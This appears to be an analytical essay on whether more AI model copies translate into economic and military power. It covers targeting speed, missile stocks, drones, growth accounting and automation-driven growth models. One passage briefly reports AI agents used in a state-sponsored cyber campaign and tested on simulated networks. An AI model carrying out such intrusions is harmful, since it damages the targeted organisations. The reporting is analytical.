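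The result suggests that the first AI tools help a lot but further copies add little. If 20 people with good software can do this job, a country with seven times as many AI workers has little use for the extra ones in that role. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. At that pace, one unit could make 13,000 decisions in 13 hours, whereas American forces took 38 days to strike that many targets in Iran.

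A larger war would require more analysis. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, estimates that a campaign against China could involve more than 100,000 aim points, the exact spots that weapons must hit, according to Defense Daily. The 1991 campaign had 40,000 to 50,000. Analysts would also have to track moving targets. This is a good reason to want more AI workers, but hitting so many aim points would also use up munitions quickly.

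### Ten times the targets, the same missiles

Suppose a force has 100 missiles, needs one for each target, and has time to analyse 200 possible targets. Twenty of these targets, such as command posts, are worth 10 points each, and the rest are worth 1 point each. The force destroys the 20 valuable targets and 80 ordinary ones, scoring 280 points. With ten times the analysis, it examines 2,000 possible targets and finds 200 valuable ones. It still strikes 100 targets, but all are valuable, so it scores 1,000 points.

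Analysing another 18,000 targets would add nothing unless some of them were even more valuable. If the enemy had only 60 valuable targets, the force could score at most 640 points, however many AI workers it had.

Something similar may have happened in Iran. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, well below the first day's total. O'Connor writes that by July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But Cooper says the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Both could be right, since a government can lose many of its weapons and still refuse to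 give in.

Faster targeting can also spread mistakes. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, but media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Extra AI copies working from the same outdated record would probably have repeated the error, but copies assigned to look for newer evidence might have caught it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to help prevent such harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

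### Missiles take years to replace

The war used up advanced missiles much faster than factories could replace them. The table combines estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, from Military Times' *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans* (2026) and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, while Tomahawks strike distant targets on land.

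| Missile | American stock, before the war to August 2026 | Made per year | Planned per year | Months until delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 to about 800 | about 650 | 2,000 | 42 |
| THAAD | 452 to about 250 | 96 | 400 | 53 |
| Tomahawk | down by more than 1,000 | under 200 | over 1,000 | 34 from signing the contract |

About half of the new Patriots go to other countries. The military keeps the size of its stocks secret, but people familiar with Pentagon data told CNN's Winkie and Cohen that the CSIS estimates of interceptor stocks were close to the internal figures. President Trump disputes the shortage and says the country has "massive amounts" of munitions, according to *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

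Past orders largely determine how fast stocks recover. American forces also fired over 1,100 JASSMs, which are air-launched cruise missiles, but Park expects that stock to recover within about a year because the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade. New orders take much longer to fill. The Pentagon expects to need six months to sign its next JASSM contract and another 36 to receive the first missile. Even if AI workers did all the contract work instantly, the first missile would still take three years to arrive.

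AI workers may also find new suppliers or simplify a design. But *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary for the British think tank RUSI, points out that faster contracts don't shorten the time rocket motors need to cure. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* calls solid rocket motors the biggest constraint on production.

Better decisions can make existing stocks last longer. If crews fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, 800 interceptors are enough for 400 missiles, or for 533 if better tracking lets crews fire an average of 1.5. But tracking requires radars, and the RUSI commentary reports that Iran damaged at least a dozen radars and satellite terminals. It warns of crews using 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile. At that rate, 800 would be enough for at most 80 missiles. The United States has only 13 THAAD radars,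 according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and they may take longer to replace than the interceptors.

Cheaper weapons can replace some of these missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that JDAMs, ordinary bombs with a guidance kit, are plentiful and as precise as Tomahawks, but aircraft must fly over enemy territory to drop them. The missile shortage therefore matters most before an attacker has destroyed the enemy's air defences. In war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS published in 2023, American forces typically ran out of their long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. More AI workers could have helped those forces choose which ships to hit, but could not have given them more missiles to fire.

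### Cheap drones and scarce pilots

Ukraine has made small attack drones cheap enough to use in huge numbers. The country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, by its government's count. Many were small attack drones costing around $500, which a pilot steers through a camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, even though most attack drones failed to reach their targets.

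When drones are plentiful, a shortage of trained pilots can limit their use, so software that does the pilots' job is very valuable. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software for steering a drone through the last part of its flight had raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, or roughly five times as many hits from the same number of drones. But this gain comes from better software rather than from running more copies of an AI in a data centre. The software usually runs on a small chip inside the drone, because jamming can cut the radio link. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that relatively simple models can guide cheap drones against much more expensive weapons, so limits on large AI systems would miss much of the danger.

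Cheap drones therefore shift the shortage towards motors, batteries and explosives. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the parts that Ukraine uses, which gives it an advantage that American data centres don't offset. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists a reliable drone supply chain among the most urgent needs of a military that adopts AI. The lesson from Ukraine applies less to Taiwan, because most of Ukraine's small attack drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Drones that can cross it cost much more.

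### Cyber operations and other digital work

Extra AI workers may keep more of their value in cyberattacks, which don't require aircraft or missiles. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on simulated networks with no active defenders. Giving the agents ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The improvement was still much less than tenfold, and it came from letting agents work for longer rather than from running more of them.

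Real cyberattacks also depend on people and on the target. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the group broke into only a few of the organisations. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

A cyberattacker needs an unrepaired software flaw and a route to it, and using the flaw may reveal it to the defenders. Defenders can also use AI workers to find and repair flaws. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the balance between attack and defence also depends on who has access to the best systems and how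 expensive they are to run. If the best systems need a lot of compute, the country with more chips has an advantage.

Intelligence analysis also needs few machines once sensors have collected the data. According to the Washington Institute, AI cut the time needed to send threat warnings to American cockpits from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds. Extra copies can hardly improve on that speed, but they could translate intercepted messages that nobody has time to read. But if a satellite photographs an airfield only twice a day, more copies cannot reveal what happened between the photographs.

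Factory capacity limits the value of additional weapons designers. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Air Force programme that gave companies seven months to produce flyable prototypes of a cheap weapon, but the general in charge of Air Force weapons warned that production lines were too small and too few for a future war. Novelly and Williams (2026), in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*, report that experts don't expect low-cost designs to solve the munitions shortage immediately. AI workers might help most by designing weapons that existing factories can make faster.

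### A short war or a long contest

Such improvements matter more over years than during a short war. If AI workers redesigned an interceptor so that a factory could make 720 a year instead of 600, the country would gain 13 extra interceptors during a 39-day war but 600 over five years. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told lawmakers in April 2026 that manufacturers would need one to two years to expand and that this would not be soon enough, according to Fox News' *Vance pushes back on report of stockpile concerns*.

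*Engines of Power* (2021) expects AI, like electricity, to change armed forces over a long period. It argues that a broad base of AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers, because someone has to adapt general tools to many military jobs. A large AI workforce could provide some of that engineering. But *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that even if a superintelligent AI designed a complete missile defence, existing industry might still limit how fast a country could build it.

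A brief advantage in intelligence or cyber operations could decide a war before production matters. In June 1967, Israel used detailed knowledge of Egypt's air bases to destroy most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours, and it won the war in six days. But Israel also had the aircraft and trained crews to exploit what it knew. A cyberattack that blinded air defences for one night might have a similar effect, but it may need months of preparation inside the enemy's networks, so extra AI workers would have to start long before the war. Early success also doesn't always end a war quickly. In Iran, the opening strikes killed the supreme leader within a day, but the fighting hadn't ended by November.

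*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises some writers' view that a country with sufficiently advanced AI could overpower its rivals despite their nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that to do this, the country would have to undermine its rivals' ability to threaten retaliation. More AI workers might help it find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. But to find submarines, it would also need ships, aircraft and underwater sensors, and it would have to destroy nearly all the submarines before they could fire.

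## Does past growth from adding workers and capital predict what AI copies will do?

Countries have grown before by adding inputs on a huge scale, and economists have measured how much growth this produced. Extensive growth comes from using more workers, machines and other inputs, while intensive growth comes from getting more output from the same inputs, for instance through better methods. If a farmer doubles her harvest by renting a second field and hiring a second worker, that is extensive growth. If she switches to a better seed instead, that is intensive growth, and she can sow the seed on every field she rents later.

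Adding copies of an unchanged AI is extensive growth. The best-known earlier cases are the Soviet Union and four East Asian economies: Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Splitting growth into its sources

Economists separate the two kinds of growth with an equation called growth accounting:

growth of output = labour's share × growth of labour + capital's share × growth of capital + growth of total factor productivity

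The shares are the fractions of national income that workers and owners of capital receive. They can serve as weights if each input earns its marginal value, as in the CES model. In that case, 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% when workers receive 60% of income.

Suppose a country's output grows by 5% in a year, its labour by 2% and its capital by 6%, and workers receive 60% of income. Labour contributes 1.2 percentage points (0.6 × 2) and capital 2.4 (0.4 × 6). The remaining 1.4 points are productivity growth, the intensive part of growth. Nobody observes this part directly, so any error in the other figures carries over into it.

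### Young's estimate for Singapore

In the early 1990s, most economists believed that productivity in the four East Asian economies was rising exceptionally fast. Young (1994) checked this in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, using census and investment records. He gave more weight to workers whose age, sex and education usually brought higher pay, so a better-educated workforce counted as more labour. The table shows what his figures imply for 1966–1990 (to 1991 for Hong Kong), in percentage points a year.

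| | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, without farming | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, without farming | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

In the published version, Young (1995) put Singapore's productivity growth at 0.2% a year. The half-point revision shows that the estimate is sensitive, but both figures are close to zero. Productivity in the other three economies grew at an ordinary pace for the time. For comparison, it grew 1.4% a year in the United States between 1947 and 1973 and 4.1% a year in Japan between 1952 and 1973.

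Hong Kong and Singapore make the clearest comparison, since both are small trading cities. Singapore raised investment from 11% of output in 1960 to over 40% in the 1980s, while Hong Kong's share stayed roughly constant. Singapore's residents gave up far more consumption to fund this investment, but output per worker grew somewhat more slowly there, at 4.0% a year compared with 4.7% in Hong Kong.

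### Krugman and the Soviet Union

*The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994) brought Young's results to a wide audience by comparing Singapore with the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, many Western observers feared that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Economists who measured the sources of Soviet growth found that it came from more workers, more schooling and above all more machinery, with little or no improvement in efficiency. Some of them predicted the slowdown long before it was visible.

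Krugman argued that Singapore had also grown through "perspiration rather than inspiration". The employed share of its population had risen from 27% to 51% and could not double again. More than half of its workers had no formal education in 1966, but by 1990 two thirds had completed secondary school. He concluded that Singapore was unlikely to grow as fast in the future.

He illustrated the slowdown with a country where each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year. The return on equipment is 40% a year, and the country invests a fifth of its output, so output grows by 8% in the first year. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, the return might have fallen to 25% or 30%, and growth would be 5% or 6%.

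These returns imply a σ between about 0.9 and 1.4 in the CES formula. At σ = 0.5, the return would have fallen to 16%. The Soviet economy may have been closer to that case. In 1970 Martin Weitzman estimated a σ of about 0.4 between capital and labour in Soviet industry. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet productivity growth had stayed roughly constant since 1950, and blamed the slowdown in output growth on a low σ. It also noted that Japan and South Korea had raised capital faster than output without stagnating as the Soviet Union did. Extra inputs therefore seem to lose value faster in some economies than in others, perhaps because market firms could move into new products more easily than Soviet factories could.

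### Hsieh's reply

Growth accounting can also measure productivity growth from what workers and capital earn. In the earlier numerical example, if the shares of income stay constant, pay per worker rises by 3% (5 − 2) and earnings per unit of capital fall by 1% (5 − 6). Weighting these by the shares gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4%, the same productivity growth we found earlier. If workers earn more and owners of capital earn only slightly less per unit, the economy must be producing more from its inputs.

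Singapore's capital grew three percentage points a year faster than its output, while capital's share of income hardly changed. The return on each unit of capital should therefore have halved over 24 years. In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, Hsieh (2002) found that it had stayed constant. His estimate of Singapore's productivity growth was more than two percentage points a year higher than estimates based on quantities of output, labor and capital. The gap was one point for Taiwan, and there was little difference for South Korea and Hong Kong.

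The disagreement matters because two points a year would have made Singapore about 60% more efficient by 1990. Hsieh thought Singapore's national accounts were wrong. *Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (Fernald and Neiman, 2010) explains how they could be right. The government favoured foreign and state-linked firms with cheap land, tax holidays and loans at about three points below the bank rate. Tax rates for foreign manufacturers fell from about 40% to under 10%, so their capital became cheaper to use even though market interest rates did not fall. Pure profit also made up roughly a quarter of national income, and this share was shrinking. Market interest rates would not reflect either change.

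After correcting for them, Fernald and Neiman find that Singapore's technology got slightly worse over the period, which is close to Young's result and supports it. Efficiency fell in the favoured industries, which grew by almost 10% a year, and rose in the rest, which grew by about 6%. This doesn't settle the question, because Fernald and Neiman lacked separate data on the capital and labour in each group and had to treat whole industries as either favoured or fully competitive.

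Economists also disagree about what the accounts can show. Park and Lau (2015) describe a second camp, which credits Asian growth to learning and absorbing foreign technology. New machines often bring new methods, and firms that learn quickly have more reason to buy machines. If Singapore's firms had not learned to make new products, the same investment might have earned much less, and we could not tell this from the equation.

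### What happened after 1990

Singapore's growth slowed from 8.5% a year before 1990 to about 7% in the 1990s and about 4% between 2011 and 2019. This fits Krugman's forecast, but growth usually slows as a country catches up with the richest ones, whatever caused the growth. Singapore's economy did not stagnate as the Soviet Union's did, and its output per person is now higher than America's.

Krugman was less accurate about China. He thought that growth of 7% a year until 2010 was more realistic than 10%, but official figures show that China averaged about 10%. He had allowed for some efficiency gains there and warned that Chinese statistics were poor.

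The slowdown also came late. Singapore's output rose nearly eightfold between 1966 and 1990 with no gain in productivity, according to Young's figures. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents were in 1960, compared with 72% outside Asia. The New York Review of Books reports that incomes in the four economies grew by more than 5% a year on average from 1960 to 2007, enough to multiply them about tenfold.

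Extensive growth also brought military power. Soviet factories built more tanks than Germany's during the Second World War, and the country later matched the American nuclear arsenal, though its people suffered terribly under forced industrialisation. Adding inputs isn't necessarily a mistake just because returns eventually diminish. A government deciding whether to add more has to compare what the next ones would bring with what it would have to give up for them.

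### AI copies as one more input

Young, Krugman and Hsieh wrote about people and machines, so applying their work to AI copies is an inference. Their work applies best when the copies do a fixed set of jobs and all complementary inputs stay constant.

Suppose AI copies do work that accounts for 2% of a country's output, and their number triples every year. If σ = 1, their share of income stays at 2%, and they add about 2.2% to output each year. If σ = 0.5, their share shrinks as their number grows, so they add 1.35% in the first year, 0.45% in the second and 0.15% in the third. In that case, a growth accountant who used the first year's share for every year would greatly overestimate the copies' contribution.

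Copies could run into this problem much sooner than Singapore's machines did. Capital per unit of labour in Singapore took 24 years to quadruple, while computing power per industrial robot quadruples in about 15 months at the growth rates given earlier. Firms would have far less time to train people, build factories and find new uses for the copies.

Singapore's experience is also somewhat encouraging, because capital's share of income barely moved in Young's figures. With a fixed range of products and σ at 0.5, a quadrupling of capital per unit of labour would have cut that share from 53% to about 22%. One possible reason for the difference is trade, since a small country can shift towards capital-intensive goods and export them without much effect on world prices. A small country with many AI copies could export software or design work in the same way, but a country with most of the world's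 copies would push down the price of its own exports.

### Research and management

Copies that do research differ from the machines Singapore added because they can find methods that make other inputs more productive. A better way to cast metal raises the output of workers and machines in every foundry, whereas an extra copy doing foundry work adds only its own labor. A method that makes all inputs 5% more productive adds 5% to output regardless of how many copies there are. At σ = 0.5, that is more than an economy gains by going from ten to a hundred times its original number of copies. Krugman cites Robert Solow's estimate that technological progress accounts for 80% of the long-term rise in American income per person. Adding researchers is extensive growth, but the methods they find produce intensive growth in the rest of the economy, though a shortage of experiments may limit how many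 methods they find.

But a country also has to use what its researchers discover. By the 1980s, the Soviet Union had more research scientists and engineers than the United States by most counts, yet its factories were slow to adopt new methods. A manager who stopped a production line to install better equipment risked missing that month's output target.

The effect of copies on management is harder to classify. When AI workers raised output by 48% in the earlier example of ten milling machines, they added no machines, so most of the gain would count as productivity. Better management can help real firms too. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports an experiment in which free advice from consultants raised productivity at Indian textile firms by 17% in the first year. Much of the advice covered routine practices that many firms elsewhere already used, such as recording faults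 and tracking stock. A second team giving the same advice would have added little. If copies only spread known practices, their effect on growth will fade once most firms have adopted those practices, just as the effect of rising employment faded when Singapore could no longer double the share of people in work. The effect could last much longer if copies keep finding better ways to organise a firm, but nobody has yet observed them at work for long enough to tell whether they will.

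## Can AI workers remove the limits on their own value?

The ceilings calculated so far assume a fixed supply of complements as the number of AI workers grows. But a scarce input becomes expensive, which gives people a reason to make more of it or find a replacement. AI workers could do much of that work, which would raise the ceiling on their own value.

The CES formula shows how strong this incentive becomes. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in copies multiplies the value of complements relative to a copy's work by a hundred. Even a copy that is bad at making machines might then be worth more making them than doing desk work.

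Suppose AI workers can make complements, but badly. If all the original copies switched to this job, they would add only 1% to the original stock. The table shows the most the country can produce at σ = 0.5 and s = 1/3 by dividing its copies between the two jobs.

| Copies | Output, complements fixed | Output, copies can also make complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 2.6 |
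| 1,000 times | 1.50 | 14 |

AI workers' ability to make complements hardly affects output when there are ten times as many copies, but raises it almost tenfold when there are a thousand times as many. With this ability, the marginal value of a copy stops falling at about 4% of its initial level, and output no longer has a ceiling.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that AI workers can produce complements immediately and without other inputs. A robot factory also needs metal, power and a building permit, and if the country can't get more of one of these, that input becomes the new bottleneck.

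### Research aimed at the bottleneck

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's growth model leaves out much of this response. In the model, all ideas add to a single stock of knowledge, Q. A machine's productivity at task i is Q^θ·f(i), where θ measures how much ideas improve machines and f(i) measures how well the task suits machines. Because f(i) never changes, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. But Coey expects firms to have intense incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold output back.

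Suppose an economy has 20 essential tasks, and one of them, the bottleneck, lags far behind the rest. It also has 20 research teams, each of which can improve one task by 1% a year. If each team works on a different task, the bottleneck improves by 1% a year. If all 20 work on the bottleneck, it improves by 20% a year, or by about 4.5% if duplicated work means progress rises only with the square root of the number of teams. But the bottleneck may lag because it is hard to improve. If research on it is a tenth as productive, each of these rates is a tenth as large.

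Firms in the model respond to scarcity by switching more tasks to machines when wages rise, but they can't pay researchers to make machines better at a particular task. Although Coey was writing about the January draft, Jones and Tonetti kept the single stock of knowledge in March.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers grow through investment in AI. This would make up for the slow growth of the human workforce, though only in tasks that digital workers can do. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

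### How fast might growth accelerate?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In the first of two runs, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year.

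The projections have changed between drafts. The table shows growth in income per person if AI continues past patterns, with dates read from the charts. The last column compares income with what it would be if growth stayed constant.

| Version (2026) | Growth in 2040 | In 2060 | In 2080 | Extra income by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft and February slides | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 19% |
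| March draft | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 13% |
| May slides | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 15% |

The introduction to the March draft says growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, but the draft's chart seems to show that rate around 2060. Growth accelerates slowly in either case.

Growth is much faster with the computer industry's numbers, reaching 9.6% in 2040 in the March draft and 13% in Jones's May slides. According to the March draft, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

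This simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run American rate, and growth explodes after about 40 years. If the faster growth began only in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He says he and Jones disagree almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general human labour, and he thinks the model would match his forecast if it used his assumptions.

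### Why the last tasks matter so much

Jones and Tonetti can't tell from past data whether machines will eventually do every task, so they simulate three possibilities.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | If AI continues past patterns | If all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| None, after some date | Growth explodes | Growth explodes |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Growth explodes |
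| 3% of tasks, permanently | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If AI continues past patterns, income follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years, so even decades of new data might not show which case applies.

The last tasks to be automated matter because each halving of the share of tasks that people do raises output by the same proportion. If all tasks are equally important, machines are practically unlimited, and displaced people move into the remaining work, each halving multiplies output by about 2.7 at σ = 0.3. Cutting the human share from 2% to 1% therefore raises output by the same proportion as cutting it from 40% to 20%, but requires automating only a hundredth of all tasks instead of a fifth. These gains end if automation stops while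 people still do 3% of tasks.

The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings and comforting confused dementia patients for several decades. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

The 19% in the table is very uncertain. It comes from the formula

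long-run growth = Φ·n/(1−Φ)

where n here is population growth, which they set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Their estimate for private business is Φ = 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, growth would approach 9%, and if it were 0.98, 49%. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. The computer industry's numbers give a Φ of about 2, mainly because the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks by 4% a year instead of 1.7%.

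### When output pays for more compute

If AI raises output, some of the extra output can also pay for chips and data that make later AI systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues analyse such feedback loops, building on Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's general theory of how several kinds of innovation and economic growth reinforce one another.

Their method uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the amount by which it improves each year, and C the capability of AI systems. With people and compute held constant, progress keeps accelerating if

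ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C)·ε(C,A) > 1

ε(Ȧ,A) is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. The product is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, multiplied by the effect of capability on research. In words, a 1% gain in efficiency must speed up further gains by more than 1%. If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

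The same rules extend to the economy. Let q be the strength of the loop from capability to output, from output to spending on compute, and from compute back to capability. A 1% gain in capability then leads to another q%, which leads to another q² %, and so on. When q is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1−q), and the condition becomes

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C)·ε(C,A)/(1−q) > 1

The earlier estimate was that AI makes research 9% more productive per capability point, when 15% would be needed. If that estimate is right, the total without the economic loop is about 0.6, so q must exceed 0.4.

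That condition is hard to meet. If compute grows in proportion to output, and capability in proportion to compute, a 1% gain in capability must raise output by at least 0.4% to meet it. If the gain works like having 1% more copies, it raises output by 1% times the copies' share of income. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, this share falls from 33% to about 5% when the number of copies rises tenfold. The economic loop therefore weakens as bottlenecks appear, unless AI takes over new tasks. AI companies can delay this by attracting a larger share of the economy's investment, but that share can't grow forever.

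Data could strengthen the loop in the same way if firms used the extra output to collect more data. But spending takes time to become useful equipment, and Epoch AI's GATE model, which includes the economic loop, makes rapid expansion more expensive. In one example setting, a country that spends the full value of its ordinary machines on new ones in a year increases their number by only 73%. The costs for computer chips can rise even more steeply.

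### Robots that build robots

Robots could eventually make the machines that AI workers need, including more robots. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats this as one of three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and direct robots that make more chips.

In a note they call rough, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could go if human constraints didn't matter. Better software could have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 10 trillion. Better chip technology could multiply compute by about 100 with today's approach and by about a million near the physical limit for ordinary computing. Making more chips could multiply it by about 100,000 using energy available on Earth. Even if these estimates are right, they don't show how quickly a country could build the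 factories.

Davidson and Hadshar did estimate speeds in a separate 2025 essay for Forethought, *The Industrial Explosion*. They argued that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could double in number about once a year. That estimate assumes today's physical technology, AI that does all the thinking, and robots that can do all the manual work. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

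Suppose a robot, together with its share of mines, factories and power plants, costs $200,000 to build and produces $200,000 worth of goods a year. If all those goods go into building more robots, their number doubles in a year. If half go to consumers, doubling takes 1.7 years. But if every robot needs a precision part whose supply grows by only 10% a year, the number of robots built each year can't grow faster than that, however productive the other factories are.

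The world's stock of industrial robots grew 9% last year, a rate at which it doubles about every eight years. The United States has about 430,000 robots and nearly 70 million manual workers, so it would need more than seven doublings to have one robot per worker. That would take about 59 years at 9% a year, or a little over seven years if the stock doubled annually. Today's robots can't run such factories by themselves, so annual doubling could begin only after robots became much more capable and people built the first factories for them.

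### Which limits could ease first?

The waits in the table are rough guesses based on the examples in earlier sections.

| Limit | How AI workers could ease it | Possible wait | What could remain scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and design | Write better tools, simplify products, improve schedules | Days to months | Tests, data and people's approval |
| Robots and factories | Design them, direct builders, later control robot labour | Years | Precision parts, metals and skilled builders |
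| Power plants and grids | Plan sites, speed up engineering, direct construction | Years | Turbines, transformers and permits |
| Biological time | Choose better experiments, develop substitutes for animal and human trials | Years to decades | Slow diseases and long-term side effects |
| Law and consent | Draft rules, provide evidence, make AI safer | Weeks to decades | Agreement from voters, officials and buyers |

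AI workers can remove software limits first because they can write and copy software without waiting for anyone to build equipment. Biological processes may be harder to speed up than construction, because no amount of equipment makes a disease progress faster.

Law and consent have no fixed place in this order. A government can waive a permit within weeks in an emergency, while people might refuse AI therapists for generations. AI workers can give people reasons to consent, but an accident involving AI could make people less willing.

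### When a temporary bottleneck lasts too long

A limit on the value of AI workers can determine which country is ahead after five years, even if the limit disappears a year later. Suppose countries A and B have equal complements, but A starts with seven times as many copies. Both triple their copies every year. B's complements grow by 20% a year throughout. A's grow by 10% a year for five years, then double every year because its robots can build more robots. The CES formula with s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5 gives the outputs below, relative to B's starting output.

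| Year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 77 | 9.3 |

A produces far more than B by the tenth year. But in the fifth year B's output is more than 50% higher, even though A still has seven times as many copies. By then A has far more copies than its machines can use, so losing six sevenths of them would cut its output by less than 1%.

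The result depends on σ. At σ = 2, A would lead throughout because its copies could replace enough of the missing complements. At σ = 0.5, the result depends most on how soon A's robots start building robots. If they started after three years instead of five, A would overtake B in the fourth year.

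## Does the country with the larger AI workforce still win?

In the last example, country A had seven times as many copies as B throughout, yet it produced less than B from the second year to the fifth because it lacked machines. The claim that the larger AI workforce wins rests on four premises:

1. Chips determine how many copies a country can run.
2. More copies produce proportionally more value.
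3. That value becomes national power.
4. A rival with fewer copies can't make up the difference with other inputs.

Heim's argument in his RAND commentary could hold even if the second premise is only roughly true. Ten times the workers would only need to produce much more, and more than a rival could produce by other means.

### Can efficiency replace chips?

A country that is short of chips could run more copies of its AI models on each one. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, Somala calculated that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but ran its models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much AI work. He based the efficiency figure on DeepSeek's R1 model, which he estimated was about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1.

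Prices probably exaggerate the difference in efficiency. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price, but a price can include a large profit. DeepSeek also published its methods, and Rhodium Group expected developers outside China to adopt them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses computing power more efficiently.

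Somala also thought chips one generation old could do 60% to 70% as much of this work as new ones. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the gap between a GB300 and an older H200 was far larger, at about 40 to one.

Chips therefore do roughly determine the number of copies, if we count their total computing power and not just the number of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of only about three to one, but noted that the gap in computing power was larger. That gap may also grow. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate that American production of AI computing power this year will be 43 to 111 times that of Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

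### What a tenfold lead is worth

Suppose A and B have equal complements and equally good models, A has ten times as many copies, and s is 1/3. The table shows A's output as a multiple of B's, and the multiple of A's complements that B would need to match A's output.

| Copies in A and B | A's output, σ = 0.5 | Complements B needs | A's output, σ = 2 | Complements B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1.43 times B's | 1.8 times A's | 2.96 times B's | 4.3 times A's |
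| 100 and 10 | 1.04 times B's | 1.05 times A's | 5.4 times B's | 20 times A's |

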